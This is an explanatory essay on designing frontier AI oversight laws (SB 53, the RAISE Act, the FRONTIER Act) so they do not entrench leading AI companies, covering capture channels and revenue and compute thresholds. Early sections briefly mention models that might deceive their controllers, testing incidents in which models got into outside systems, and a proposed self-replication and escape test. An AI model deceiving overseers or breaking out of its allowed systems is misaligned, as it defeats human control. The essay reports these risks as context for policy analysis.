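# Design features meant to keep frontier AI oversight from favouring incumbents

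## The oversight proposals and the complaint about them

Frontier AI oversight consists of laws, bills and proposals that put special duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the US activity has been in the states. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as relying on transparency and public reporting about catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory audits by outside assessors, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Congress has its own bills, and some proposals would let a government agency block a model. Critics on both the left and the right have persistently complained that these rules will end up protecting the large companies they regulate.

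### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Most US laws and bills on frontier AI cover models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than three thousand years to do that many, so a developer has to run ten thousand or more chips in parallel for months. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

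The training-compute threshold stands in for danger, which is harder to measure. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could severely harm public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they wanted apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. Their definition excludes narrow systems, even very dangerous ones, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise to write into law, and suggested a very large amount of training computation as a first way to identify frontier models.

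They were concerned with large harms. A model might let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out unprecedented cyberattacks, mass-produce disinformation tailored to each reader, or deceive the people trying to control it. Later lists are similar. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the June 2026 proposal from Anthropic, a leading developer, names cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Some of this is no longer hypothetical. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, described several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing. Bias, copyright and lost jobs are also serious, but frontier oversight mostly leaves them to other laws.

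Very few companies can pay for training on this scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five laboratories. Drafters also want the number to be small, because the heaviest duties are easiest to justify where the danger is greatest. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked for requirements that apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups, small developers and most researchers.

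Most of that handful are incumbents, meaning companies already established at the frontier, with the revenue and staff to absorb regulation. A frontier law therefore falls on incumbents almost by definition, and nobody disputes that it burdens them. The complaint is that it could also harm a company that wants to become the sixth laboratory, and the public, if the five turn out to have written the rules.

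### Altman at the Senate, and the paper that followed

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). A licence here means official permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, and Altman agreed that it should.

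Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside machines. Experts independent of the company and the agency would audit the results. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme, and Altman said that he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked whether other people could do it, Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations.

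The exchange was lighthearted, and there is no reason to think Altman meant anything by it, but it already contained much of the later complaint. A leading company was asking for a licence, describing the tests, and offering to suggest the examiners. Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and many of his colleagues had built careers on the opposite idea.

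Two details in the record complicate the cynical reading. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, was the first witness to ask for anything like drug approval. He agreed with Altman about licensing and wanted a safety review before any wide release. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, thought a new agency unnecessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Licensing therefore had support beyond the incumbents, and not all large companies favoured it. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. That makes the proposal less of a burden on the start-ups of the day, but it does not help a newcomer who reaches the frontier later.

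*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, two months after the hearing, set out the idea more carefully. It proposed safety standards, reporting duties so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcement, with licences as the strictest option. Its industry ties were easy for critics to see. Of the 24 authors, eight listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of the other authors came from universities and research institutes. According to a note in the paper, authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor an employer's endorsement.

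Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that a regulator without enough expertise depends on the industry for knowledge, which can lead to capture and weak enforcement. They also warned, more awkwardly for their own proposal, that "regulation can increase the power of incumbents" even when the regulator has the experts it needs. They urged drafters to actively design against this, and suggested bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, relying on independent expertise, reassessing the rules regularly, and making officials wait before joining a company they used to regulate. Elsewhere they suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

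The text alone cannot settle whether the passage is candour or cover, and it probably doesn't matter very much. If staff at the leading laboratories agree that even a well-run regulator can strengthen those laboratories, then good intentions are not enough to resolve the complaint, and the law has to be designed to address it.

### The dispute in 2026

Three years later, AI companies were again asking for oversight. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that President Trump had issued an executive order on AI and that Amodei wanted the government to go further by making testing mandatory. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would run the tests, and a government agency could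 block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the technical inspection aircraft must pass before they fly. Critics could see the proposal as a licence whether or not he called it one.

OpenAI followed on 9 September with its own call for mandatory national rules. Lehane anticipated the critics, writing that a federal framework should deal with frontier risks without "entrenching incumbents" or becoming a way to restrict open models. He also argued that the leading laboratories now largely set their own safety rules, and that public standards with independent checks would take that private power away from them. This is a fair point about the status quo, but it leaves open who would have the most say over the public standards.

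In a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei then asked the major companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators into their offices. He wanted the US government to mediate the talks, or at least enable them, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree among themselves to hold back a product. The same law meant his request was bound to cause trouble.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied from the right. In remarks quoted in Erick Erickson's Townhall column, he told the companies to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law, and called what they wanted to form a "cartel". He said that if they insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". He also denied that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was independent of Anthropic. Erickson makes a similar case at greater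 length, but he admits at the end of the column that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it, so Sacks's remarks are better evidence of what critics on the right think.

On the left, Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, then added: "But don't let's leave the solution to Anthropic and Open AI." Three weeks later, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

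Sacks and Noah distrust the same companies but want different things. Sacks sees a framework chosen by the companies as the danger, while Noah wants regulation but objects to who is writing it. A bill that did less would partly satisfy Sacks and give Noah nothing, which is one reason "capture" is so ambiguous in this debate.

The dispute continued into December. On 30 November Amodei had set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model and government power to block training as well as release. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) answered that such regulation would rely on a network of institutions tied to Anthropic, its investors and its founders, and pointed out that the company had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech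 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal oversight bill, possibly without her Republican co-author.

### Two opposite kinds of capture

Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. People use the term for two different outcomes, and fixing one can make the other worse.

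Entrenchment is the form of capture in which rules protect incumbents from competitors. It usually happens through a cost or a permission requirement that a large company can manage and a newcomer cannot. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once decided which airlines could fly the main US routes. In forty years it never approved a new trunk carrier, or major long-distance airline, so the existing airlines were heavily regulated but also protected from new rivals.

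In capture by weakening, industry makes the rules too weak to constrain it. A possible example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing for frontier models and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did, as the essay *OpenAI policy plan* recounts. This may not have been capture, because a governor can veto a bill on its merits, and OpenAI's stated reasons were that AI safety belongs at the federal level and that the bill would create legal uncertainty and endanger innovation. OpenAI (2025) made a similar argument the next year, warning Newsom that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

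Since then OpenAI has changed course. Lehane endorsed four California bills, two of them on independent assessors and auditors, and said the company had declined to back some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI may have opposed regulation when it would have hurt the company and embraced it once it would hurt others more. But critics can accuse a company of self-interest whether it opposes a law or supports it, so the accusation is weak evidence about the law itself. Judging the law requires looking at whether each provision would keep out a competitor and whether it would still constrain the companies at the top.

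Drafters have to pass both tests at once. They can always reduce the risk of entrenchment by asking for less, with more exemptions, lighter duties and an earlier end date, and at some point a law that asks for less is exactly what an industry bent on weakening the rules would have ordered. Five design features recur in the attempts to get this right:

1. Thresholds and exemptions keep small companies, and sometimes the developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), outside some or all of the duties.
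2. Disclosure duties make a developer publish or report information about its models and their risks, but it needs nobody's permission to go ahead.
3. Evaluation by public bodies gives the testing of models to government staff, who do not depend on the developer for their pay.
4. Independent third-party audits bring in an outside assessor to check whether the developer keeps to the law and to its own safety commitments.
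5. Sunset clauses end a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

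## How regulation can entrench leading AI companies

A frontier AI law could protect incumbents in at least four ways. The usual argument is that large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't (the cost channel). A law could also make newcomers wait for an approval that incumbents already hold (the permission channel), or let incumbents shape what the rules and tests require (the standard-setting channel). And it could stay in force after the danger has passed because the companies that benefit from it defend it (the durability channel). Each channel rests on its own premises, and a drafter can close one while leaving the others open.

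The theory that regulation favours established companies is much older than AI. In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this line in its case against new technology laws. According to a summary by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Stigler's explanation was that small, organised groups lobby for laws that benefit them, especially among the legislators whose committees oversee their industry.

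Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why such laws can also be popular. He called his theory "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they had no legal competition that day. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers, though the institute accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns. The 2023 Senate hearing fits the pattern quite well, since Gary Marcus and Sam Altman both asked for licensing. But Yandle's theory doesn't settle whether the safety advocates are right. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule that prevents this may be worth having even if a large company profits from it.

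### The cost channel

Suppose that complying with a frontier law costs $5 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, and 0.1% for one with $5 billion. If both companies' profits before this cost are a tenth of revenue, compliance would use up all of the smaller company's profit and 1% of the larger company's.

The example assumes that the cost is fixed, and some of it would be. Every covered company needs someone who understands the law, and writing a safety framework is about as much work for one model as for five. But testing and incident reporting cost more for a company with more models and users. If the total cost were proportional to revenue, the smaller company would pay $50,000 when the larger paid $5 million, and neither would gain an advantage. The costs of real duties fall between these two cases, so drafters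 have some choice over how much the duties burden a small company.

The example's other, shakier assumption is that a newcomer at the frontier looks like a company with $50 million in revenue. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. An economist at a US think tank told them that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Revenue is the wrong measure of what a company funded by investors can afford. A start-up that can raise a billion dollars to train a model can presumably find another $5 million, which is 0.5% of that sum.

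That reply works only while the law is limited to companies of that size. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) pointed out that a fixed threshold will cover far more models as the frontier advances, including models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

The cost entrenches incumbents only if they also gain when their rivals pay more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in the 1980s how this can happen, calling it "raising rivals' costs". If a rule that raises everyone's costs makes rivals cut back, a large company can charge more, and it profits if its price rises by more than its own cost per unit. The company can therefore rationally support the rule. In the example, the larger company recovers its $5 million with a price rise of 0.1%, if its sales hold up. A rise of 1% would bring in $50 million.

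The argument that compliance costs protect incumbents is harder to apply to AI than it looks, because a leading laboratory's closest rivals are other leading laboratories, which can pay those costs just as easily. R Street cites research that leadership at the frontier has alternated between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and says that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Driving out one small competitor would hardly raise prices in a market like that. R Street instead concludes that fierce competition gives incumbents a reason to seek protection from the state. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that raising compliance costs would protect them.

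Privacy law provides at least one good measurement of a regulation shifting business towards large firms. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, which raised the cost and legal risk of handling personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used to show advertisements, load content and measure their visitors. According to the published version of their paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%.

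The increase came mainly among vendors that use personal data, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. Johnson and colleagues attributed the increase to websites' choice of vendors, not to any change in what users did. It did not come from the consent requests that websites showed their visitors.

This supports the cost channel, although the small vendors lost their customers before legal costs could put them out of business. Something similar could happen in AI if a bank or a hospital decides that the safest model to buy is one from a laboratory with a published safety framework and a clean audit. Exempting a start-up from the law wouldn't help it win that customer, and might hurt its chances.

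The figures warrant caution. Johnson and colleagues noted that firms may prefer larger vendors because their products are better. The AdExchanger headline *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* limits the harm to the short term. The GDPR also reached a huge number of ordinary businesses, whereas a frontier law covers a handful of developers. The study shows that the effect is real, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a market of five laboratories.

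### The permission channel

A licence can keep a newcomer out even if the application is free. Wei and colleagues note that most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI mean that incumbents support stringent rules, such as licensing requirements, to block new entrants. They trace this idea to Stigler. Altman's licensing proposal to the Senate is the obvious example.

The channel depends first on the newcomer having to wait for approval while the incumbent does not. This is only partly true in AI, because an incumbent would also need approval for each new model and might spend more time waiting if it had more models. But it could keep selling its approved models in the meantime, while the newcomer would have nothing to sell.

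Delay is also unusually expensive in this market. Ball expected any capability available at a high cost to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If costs fall at a steady rate and prices follow them, a newcomer that waits six months for permission can sell what it has built for only about a third of the original price.

The argument also assumes that the regulator will favour companies it already knows. It has an incentive to do so, because an official who approves a dangerous model will face public scrutiny, whereas few people will notice a harmless model that never came out. Critics fear a repeat of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided whether the market needed another airline. Amodei compared his proposal to aircraft inspection, which only checks whether an aircraft is safe to fly, so any number of manufacturers can pass. If the test for AI models really is about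 safety, the board is a poor precedent for it. But if nobody can say in advance what would count as a pass, the regulator has about as much discretion as the board had.

Keeping newcomers out can sometimes benefit the public, though the argument treats it as a harm. A developer that can't stop its model from helping with a weapon should not release it, however small the company is. A licence also gives the government leverage over incumbents, who have far more revenue to lose if an agency withdraws a model. The permission channel is therefore a reason to be very careful with licences, but a weaker reason to rule them out when the danger is great enough.

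### The standard-setting channel

Frontier AI laws typically require developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but give much less detail about what counts as a good assessment. Tests written into a statute would soon be out of date, so in practice agencies, standards bodies, auditors and the developers' own frameworks supply that detail.

Incumbents have an advantage because they know how their models work and employ many of the people who can test them. Entrepreneurs who haven't founded their companies yet also have no lobbyists, while incumbents, as R Street points out, have already paid the fixed cost of organising politically.

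A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law, so that it has little more to spend while its competitors have to come up to the same level. This is close to an ideal case of what Salop and Scheffman call raising rivals' costs. Other interviewees worried that companies were already setting the agenda through voluntary measures such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of self-regulation can often be beneficial. That is fair, because the best available practice will often belong to an incumbent, and it would be a mistake to reject it for that reason.

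Companies' influence can start even earlier, with the terms policymakers use. The official schedule of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit used the term "frontier AI", which echoed the name of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, as Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* noted. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines more broadly how companies' safety techniques and evaluation frameworks also serve as a means of legal influence.

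One recent study offers mildly reassuring evidence about how far incumbents control the information that reaches regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and sorted the evidence cited in each comment by type. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

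Anyone can file a public comment, so the advantage of incumbents ought to be smallest here. The study counted what commenters cited, and didn't measure whether the comments influenced the agency. Tran and colleagues review earlier work on that question, and the results are mixed. Some researchers found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another researcher examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

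Even if incumbents control the standards, they may not use them against newcomers, because making the tests easy is at least as tempting. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that some companies may be deliberately delaying or disrupting the work of AI standards bodies, which looks more like an attempt to avoid a standard than to impose one on a rival. Easy tests are bad for the public, but they don't keep start-ups out, because start-ups can pass them too. Incumbents that capture standard-setting can therefore weaken oversight as readily as they can entrench themselves, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell which is happening.

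### The durability channel

A rule can be sensible when a legislature passes it but protect incumbents ten years later. Dickinson draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why. A few companies each have a lot to gain by defending a bad rule, while members of the much larger public each lose too little to fight it. Dickinson adds that agencies find it increasingly hard to update their rules because legal procedure has made rulemaking slow and risky, a problem lawyers call ossification. A rule written early may also lock in the designs that existed at the time.

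Incumbents will defend an old rule only if it still hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. A laboratory that spends millions of dollars on required tests for a danger that no longer exists might be the first to ask for the rule's repeal. Incumbents seem most likely to defend old rules that clearly benefit particular companies, such as a requirement for a licence that few companies hold.

The scattered losers Olson describes are also better organised in AI than in most industries. Venture capital firms own stakes in many start-ups and expect to invest in future ones, so they have good reason to lobby for new entrants. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a new super PAC, a fund for political spending, whose founders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote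 "industry-friendly policies". Newcomers therefore have a lobby, but Brockman's involvement suggests that it also represents incumbents.

AI rules have not been especially hard to remove so far, though it is reasonable to worry that newly passed statutes will be. President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had set a computation threshold for reporting. Statutes are much harder to undo than executive orders, but Birhane and colleagues report that the European Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the EU's AI Act, which is a statute, before it was fully in force. A rule that isn't updated can also cover too little. Ball noted that many thresholds set before the arrival of reasoning models, which get much of their ability from training after the initial run, would have missed those models altogether.

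### What AI companies have actually sought

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that the field of AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, and sets out the harms that captured safety rules could cause. Longterm Wiki, an online reference that carries the paper's abstract, attributes the risk to technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few firms. By its account, Metcalf also found existing proposals for preventing capture insufficient or underdeveloped. The argument is about what could happen, and the same conditions would also make it easy for companies to weaken the rules, so it is unclear whether to expect capture that entrenches leading companies or capture that loosens oversight.

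In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes about how industry influences AI policy. They spoke with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings with officials in 13, and industry's influence over academic research in 10.

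Most interviewees feared that this influence would produce weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One was the economist who dismissed barriers to entry, and another said companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully, so they weren't trying to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Most interviewees also did not think companies had already captured US policy.

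These findings count against the view that entrenchment is the main danger, but the interviews are dated and their sample was small and not random. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI at the time. The point about commercialisation is also hard to maintain now that Anthropic has gone public at about $1.5 trillion, since a company with a large market to protect may want different rules from one still looking for customers.

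More recent evidence points the same way. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over how people frame the debate, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws such as antitrust and copyright. The usual justifications were all arguments for less regulation: that it stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles are also a skewed sample, because Reuters will report a public fight over a bill but is unlikely to cover a technical annex that happens to suit one laboratory.

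Weak rules can also do more harm than no rules. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) used game theory to model one company that develops a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They found that badly formulated minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the developer free-rides on the duties that the law places on the downstream company. An interviewee in Wei's study described industry seeking a similar arrangement, with duties for companies that deploy general-purpose models and fewer for those that develop them. Because many deployers are small, such a rule could be expensive for them while still being too weak on the leading developers, which would combine both kinds of capture.

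### Why a company's support proves little

Leading AI laboratories have opposed some rules and supported others, which complicates the argument that a rule must protect them if they want it. Many critics make this argument without examining how the rule would entrench the laboratories. OpenAI lobbied for the veto of California's SB 1047, although the bill covered only very large and expensive models. According to *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company also lobbied the EU to water down its AI rules so that they would not class its GPT models as "high risk". By the critics' reasoning, a laboratory's opposition should show that a rule does not entrench it, so those who thought SB 1047 favoured incumbents have to explain why OpenAI lobbied against it.

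OpenAI may have opposed the bill because it expected the burdens to outweigh any protection from competition, or because it hoped for a milder law from Congress. Its stated concern about legal uncertainty may also have been sincere. These explanations concern OpenAI's expectations and don't show how the bill would have affected a newcomer.

Smaller companies don't all take the same position on regulation either. Two of Wei's interviewees recalled that the French start-up Mistral, through its co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. Yet Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* observed during the 2023 summit that challengers as well as incumbents were asking governments to intervene. Wei's interviewees also suggested that a large company might support regulation because it sincerely cares about public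 safety, because it sees a political advantage while a competitor is doing something unpopular, or because it wants its own practices to become everyone's legal minimum. Only the last of these motives depends on the rule burdening competitors.

A company's support for a rule is still weak evidence that the rule would entrench it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company supports 60% of the rules that would entrench it and 40% of the rules that wouldn't. Someone who initially gives a new rule a 50% chance of entrenching the company should raise that to 60% on learning that the company supports it. That is reason to read the bill closely, but far too little to reject it.

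As Tran and colleagues note, Daniel Carpenter, who edited the collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with David Moss, argues that it takes more than a match between a rule and one group's wishes to establish capture. Wei and colleagues, who based their definition partly on Carpenter's, count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Even the first condition is hard to establish, because people disagree about what the public interest is. In Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

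Assessing what a provision would do is easier than proving why a company wants it. For each channel through which regulation can entrench leading companies, one can ask whether a design feature limits that effect, and whether it also weakens oversight in those companies' favour.

1. **Cost.** How much of a newcomer's money would the duty take, and does any relief for newcomers leave dangerous models unchecked?
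2. **Permission.** Does a developer need anyone's approval before it trains or releases a model, and if not, who can stop a dangerous one?
3. **Standard-setting.** Who decides what the rules and tests require, and do they know enough to do it without depending on the incumbents?
4. **Durability.** What happens to the rule if the legislature does nothing, and which companies would gain from that?

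## Thresholds that exempt small developers

The obvious way to spare small companies compliance costs is to exempt them from the law. Frontier laws already exclude most AI start-ups, because most never train a frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's RAISE Act does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models. Thresholds therefore matter to the much smaller group of companies that train very large models but don't have an incumbent's revenue. A new competitor to the incumbents would probably start out in that group.

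Drafters can exempt small developers with three main types of threshold. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of operations. A training-cost threshold covers models that cost more than a set amount to train. An entity threshold is instead based on the company, usually on its revenue or its spending on AI.

### What each threshold measures badly

A compute threshold is easy to plan around because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But the number of operations measures the effort of training rather than the danger the law is meant to address. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, noted that no machine learning research had shown models above 10^26 operations to be particularly likely to pose catastrophic risks. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended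 that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that it has to repeat. They also ask about models that keep learning after release. California's SB 53 settles some of these questions. Its count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer just below the threshold has a reason to leave it out of the count.

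The amount of computation a developer can use before reaching a training-cost threshold depends on the price of computing. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost at least $100 million. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second needs about 28 million hours for 10^26 operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent (an invented but reasonable price), that comes to $56 million, so the bill would not have covered the model. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to be covered, or 3.6 × 10^26 if the rental price halved. The legislature added the cost test because critics expected cheaper computing to bring far too many models over a fixed compute threshold. The test would have prevented this by exempting larger and larger models as computing got cheaper.

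It can also be unclear whose costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000. The research behind the training examples very likely cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research and development would come to nearly $1 billion. A regulator could defend any of these figures as the cost of the model, although the largest is about a million times the smallest.

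Revenue is much easier to audit, but a developer earns nothing from a model it hasn't released, even though someone could already steal the model or the developer could lose control of it. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2025 to $5 billion in 2026 would not enter the top tier until January 2027. And the law counts revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would have the same duties as a leading laboratory.

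Spending on AI is a better guide to what a start-up is attempting. The main difficulty is deciding what to count. The federal FRONTIER Act would count spending on security and evaluation, so each safety test a company paid for would move it slightly closer to the heavier duties. This hardly matters with a $1 billion threshold, but it would be a bad definition for a law with a lower threshold.

### The lines in six laws and bills

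Three states now use almost the same definitions, though New York adopted them only after amending its law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original RAISE Act, much like SB 1047, covered only models that required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. According to JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on training computation. The 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A start-up with rich investors but few customers could have been a large developer under the original law but isn't one under the amended law.

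Illinois also adopted California's two thresholds in SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a general-purpose model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and that the European Commission can also decide that a particular model qualifies. The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate scheme, with three tiers of developer. Its figures below come from the text of 22 July 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

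| Law or bill | Compute line | Money line |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | At least $100 million in training computation, in addition to the compute line |
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 | Top tier: over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | More than 10^26 | Top tier: same as SB 53 |
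| SB 315, Illinois | More than 10^26 | Top tier: same as SB 53 |
| AI Act, EU | More than 10^25 (presumption of systemic risk) | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending. Both over the previous 36 months, with affiliates |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue figures cover three years, so a company can pass the $50 million line with average revenue of less than $17 million a year. The $1 billion spending requirement is what keeps small companies out of the middle tier.

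### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all make their models available in the relevant states and in the EU. Alder is a start-up that has spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earned its first $40 million last year. Birch has never used more than 8 × 10^25 operations on a model. Cedar is a medium-sized company that has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years and earned $700 million last year. Its best model also took 3 × 10^26 operations.

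| Law or bill | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Outside | Covered |
| SB 53 | Basic tier | Outside | Top tier |
| RAISE Act | Basic tier | Outside | Top tier |
| SB 315 | Basic tier | Outside | Top tier |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Outside | Large (middle tier) |

At $2 per chip-hour, Alder's and Cedar's models would each have cost about $167 million to train, enough for SB 1047 to cover them. The same training at $1 per chip-hour would have cost about $83 million per model, and the bill would not have applied.

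Birch would fall outside all the American laws and bills in the table even if it earned $20 billion a year, because the compute threshold determines which companies are covered and the financial thresholds only distinguish among companies above it.

Alder gets most of the relief the drafters intended. Under the basic tier of the state laws, it has to publish a short report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. Even these duties are rather weak in California and New York, because the attorney general can seek the frontier laws' civil penalties only from large developers. The bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026) states this limit explicitly.

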